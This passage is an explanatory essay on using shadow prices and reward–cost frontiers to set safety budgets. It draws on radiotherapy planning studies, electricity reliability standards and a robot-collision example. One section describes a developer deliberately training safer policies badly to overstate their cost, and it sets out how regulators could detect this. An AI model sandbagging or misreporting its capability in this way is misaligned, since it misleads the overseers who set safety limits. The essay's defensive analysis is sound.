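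Smaller and less controlled comparisons are more favourable. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two oncologists who didn't know the source of the plans rated all nine multicriteria plans above the approved ones, but the two sets again came from different software. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* reports a median of 37 minutes of active planning for stomach cancer, against 91 with the usual method. Saving time is useful, but it is weak evidence of whether people choose well. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* warns that results vary with the physician's experience and that beginners find the choice demanding. Choosing one safety budget should be easier, since the physicians in Müller and colleagues' study handled about 9 sliders for prostate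 plans and 15 for brain plans.

Kierkels, Müller, Wheeler and their colleagues all made new plans for past patients, so they could not observe whether the new plans did less harm. Howard, Meara and colleagues write in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (2025) that it "remains to be seen" whether giving oncologists a more active role leads to better decisions for individual patients.

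### Electricity

Electricity regulators use a shadow price to set a limit on average harm. This limit, called a reliability standard, caps the expected number of hours per year in which supply falls short of demand. Building more power stations makes shortfalls rarer, so someone has to decide how many to build.

The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) sets out the calculation. One extra megawatt of capacity supplies one megawatt-hour in each hour of shortfall. If the country expects $H$ such hours a year, the extra megawatt prevents $H$ megawatt-hours of unmet demand. It is worth building as long as that energy is worth more to consumers than the capacity costs, so the best standard is

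$$H = \frac{\text{yearly cost of new capacity}}{\text{value of lost load}} = \frac{£47{,}180\text{ per MW}}{£16{,}950\text{ per MWh}} \approx 2.78 \text{ hours}.$$

The cost is for a gas turbine that runs only at peak times, and the value of lost load is what consumers lose per megawatt-hour of unmet demand. The government set the standard at three hours.

This is the rule from the previous section, with the price of tightening set equal to the marginal value of avoiding harm. The formula also gives the price at any other standard. The table uses the British cost of capacity throughout.

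| Standard (hours per year) | Cost of avoiding one more MWh of shortfall |
|---|---|
| 1 | £47,180 |
| 3 (Britain and France) | £15,727 |
| 4 (the Netherlands) | £11,795 |
| 8 (Ireland) | £5,898 |

The standards were those in force in 2013. A British minister who wanted to adopt Ireland's standard would have to argue that losing a megawatt-hour of supply does only about £5,900 of damage.

The weakest input is the value of lost load, which came from a survey of households and small businesses. Households averaged £10,290, which gives a standard of 4.6 hours, and small businesses averaged £35,490, which gives 1.3 hours. The central figure is a weighted average, so the three-hour standard is too strict for a typical household and too loose for a typical small business. The survey left out large industrial users, on the grounds that they could respond to prices or be paid to use less.

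The wording of the question mattered too. People wanted more money to accept a power cut than they would pay to avoid one. The government used the higher figures, reasoning that people feel they already own a reliable supply. A company that surveyed pedestrians about collisions would face the same choice, and asking what they would pay for safety would probably lead to a looser budget. When the government varied both the cost and the value, the best standard ranged from 0.9 to 6.4 hours.

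The SEM Committee's *Calculation of a single Value of Lost Load within the SEM* does a similar calculation for the shared electricity market of Ireland and Northern Ireland. After subtracting the new plant's running cost from the value of lost load, the European method gives $115{,}990/(17{,}909-179) \approx 6.5$ hours, compared with the existing standard of 8. The committee accepted this figure as the method's output, but had the regulators ask both governments to decide whether to set a different standard.

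Later decisions may not follow a published calculation. In 2026, Britain's Panel of Technical Experts noted that the system operator had made an ad hoc adjustment to keep reliability at the level of the previous year's recommendation. The panel said the government needed to consider whether to change the three-hour standard to match the appetite for risk shown by the way officials actually set targets.

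This shows that a government can put a limit, a price and a value on one page, where critics can dispute each number. It doesn't show that people choose better standards when they know the price, because nobody compared these standards with ones chosen without knowing it.

### Algorithms and AI safety budgets

*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019), which is closer to AI, used an online experiment and expert interviews to test an interface that displays the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness. The study mainly measures understanding. The display communicated the trade-off well, and it also affected how much people trusted the algorithm. Participants preferred different trade-offs. The paper suggests either combining individual preferences with a voting rule or giving groups an interface for negotiating, but neither would show that the resulting choice is safer.

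Surveys of decision-support methods have a similar limitation. In their 1975 review, Cohon and Marks asked whether methods gave people enough information, but people can have enough information and still choose badly.

There is no direct evidence for AI safety budgets. None of these studies compared the budgets people chose for a learned system when they saw a reward–cost frontier with those chosen by people who saw only the limit. Researchers have begun to publish frontiers for benchmark tasks. Spoor and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no earlier systematic analysis of the trade-off between return and cost. It is unclear whether any AI developer or regulator publishes a frontier for a system in use.

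A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could ask managers how many points they would give up to avoid a collision, then show the frontier to a randomly chosen half and only a list of possible limits to the rest. They could measure understanding with a few factual questions, fit by comparing each manager's budget with the one implied by that manager's stated value, and safety by the expected number of collisions. Repeating the choice two weeks later, as Müller and colleagues did with their comparisons, would show whether the managers' choices were consistent.

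### Bends that depend on the axes

People who look at a curve may pick its knee, the place where it seems to bend, without asking what the bend means. The delivery robot's frontier has a real kink that stays at 2 collisions however the graph is drawn, but the apparent knee of a smooth frontier can change with the drawing.

The location of a frontier's knee can depend on how the graph is drawn, even when the robot and its shadow prices stay the same. Suppose the frontier is $V(d) = 4\sqrt d$. One common definition of the knee is the point farthest from the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. Here that point is always a quarter of the way along the range, so extending the graph from 10 collisions to 40 moves the knee from 2.5 to 10. A viewer might instead place the knee where the curve's slope drops below 45 degrees. With equal scales on both axes, that happens at 4 collisions,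 but making the vertical axis twice as tall moves it to 16.

This effect could easily occur with published graphs. Spoor and colleagues' plots for three of the running tasks extend to a cost of about 1,000, so the customary limit of 25 is about one-fortieth of the way along the axis, but on their plot for Goal it is near the middle.

Developers can reduce the problem by giving the manager a table of the raw points, with the return and cost at each point and the shadow price between neighbouring points. They can also draw the curve over at least two ranges. If the manager's choice changes with the range, the manager was probably choosing by the curve's shape. It also helps to ask the manager first how much return they would give up to reduce cost by one unit, because they can then look for the matching shadow price instead of the bend in the curve.

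### Using the price to relax the budget

An executive who learns from the frontier that eliminating the last two collisions would lose 6 points per trip can use that figure to argue against eliminating them. The same frontier can support tightening a loose budget, but executives may make that argument less often because the company gets the points and pedestrians suffer the collisions.

Howard and colleagues' results suggest that people give up a goal when they can see what they would get for it. The team replanned treatments for 10 patients with throat cancer, trying to spare the muscles used for swallowing. The rules let planners reduce the dose to an outer region, where cancer might have spread, if that protected the muscles. The ordinary plans all met the dose goal for that region, but 3 of the 10 plans made with the sliders fell slightly short. In return, the average dose to the two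 groups of muscles fell by 2.0 and 3.4 gray. The rules allowed this trade, and it may well have been a good one, but a manager who wants a limit to hold should not rely on everyone's restraint once people can see what they would gain by missing it.

Before exploring any trade-offs, the planners locked the most important limits so that the sliders could not cross them. These were the maximum doses to the spinal cord and, where the software allowed it, the brainstem, along with the minimum coverage of the main tumour regions. A fleet manager can similarly write down an upper limit, such as 7 collisions per 1,000 trips, before seeing the frontier.

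The manager has to set this upper limit without seeing the frontier, which is the kind of choice the frontier was supposed to replace. But the limit can be fairly loose, because it only has to rule out what is unacceptable, and the manager can then use the curve to choose a tighter budget below it. If the curve shows that no policy can meet the limit, the manager can change it and record why. The limit also has to apply to the finished system. In one of Howard and colleagues' cases, the dose to the spinal canal rose by 1.8 gray when the software converted the chosen plan into one the machine could deliver. The increase broke the limit, so the patient needed a new plan.

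### Developers who gain from a high price

A company that opposes a tighter limit has a reason to report a high shadow price, and it can produce one by training the safer policies badly. Some regulators would decide against tightening the limit from 10 collisions to 2 if they were shown the weakly trained moderate policy described earlier, which earns 13 points instead of 16. The company doesn't have to falsify any measurement, and outsiders would struggle to tell deliberately bad training from an honest failure.

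The claim is easier to refute than to prove. Anyone who trains a policy with 2 collisions and more than 13 points has shown that the reported loss is too large. To do this, the regulator needs the simulator and the reward function, but not the whole frontier. Spoor and colleagues reported 23 core-hours per run, so ten seeds at each of three budgets would take 690 core-hours, compared with 5,750 for one of their sweeps. If the regulator's policies do no better, that is some evidence for the company's figure, although the regulator and the company may have used the same weak algorithm.

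The British reliability standard shows another way to limit the problem. The government took the cost of new power stations from one consultancy, the required rate of return from a second and the value of lost load from a third, rather than relying only on the generators, who would be paid for the extra capacity.

A planner can report results selectively without falsifying any calculation. Howard and colleagues generated the library of plans ten times for one patient, with the same settings. A dose limit for the upper swallowing muscles appeared achievable in seven runs but not in the other three. A planner who wanted to argue that the limit was impossible could have shown only one of those three. Reporting the raw points from every run, including discarded ones, makes such selection much harder.

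### Harms that the cost signal leaves out

A frontier shows only the harms that someone decided to count. The novices in Kierkels and colleagues' study had objectives for the saliva glands but none for the swallowing muscles. The predicted risk of a dry mouth fell by 8 percentage points, while the predicted risk of swallowing problems did not clearly change (35% to 37%). Ten years later, Howard and colleagues gave the swallowing muscles their own sliders and reduced the dose to them.

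The electricity standard has a related gap, because it counts the hours of shortfall but not their severity. Three hours with supply 1% short count the same as three hours with supply 20% short. The UK government's *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition* says the three-hour standard may not adequately reflect new risks as wind and solar come to dominate supply.

The delivery robot's collision count omits near misses and blocked wheelchair ramps. If slower robots also cause fewer near misses, giving up 500 points per collision avoided improves safety more than the collision count suggests, but if they block ramps for longer, it improves safety less. The test trips that measured collisions can also record near misses and blocked ramps, so the developer doesn't have to train new policies to find out. Both measurements belong beside the frontier. If either changes sharply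 between budgets, it probably needs its own budget.

### When safety saturates

Ray and colleagues argued that safety saturates at some threshold. If so, the marginal value $v$ is zero below the threshold and may be very high above it, so the shadow price seems not to matter.

Howard and colleagues' planners treated the brainstem roughly this way. To spare other organs, they accepted a dose to its most exposed part that was about 3 gray higher on average but well below the tolerance. Seeing the trade-offs was still useful because it showed how much the unused margin could help protect those organs.

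The argument is much less decisive if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Suppose the fleet manager believes that collisions do no lasting damage to public trust up to some number per 1,000 trips, and that each collision beyond it does 1,000 points of damage. The manager thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 6. At a budget $d$ in that range, one more collision has a $(d-2)/4$ chance of doing damage, so its expected damage is $1{,}000 \times (d-2)/4$ points. The best budget is 4 if the shadow price is 500 points per collision, 3 if it is 250, and 5 if it is 750. The manager therefore needs the shadow price to choose the budget, even though they are certain that safety saturates.
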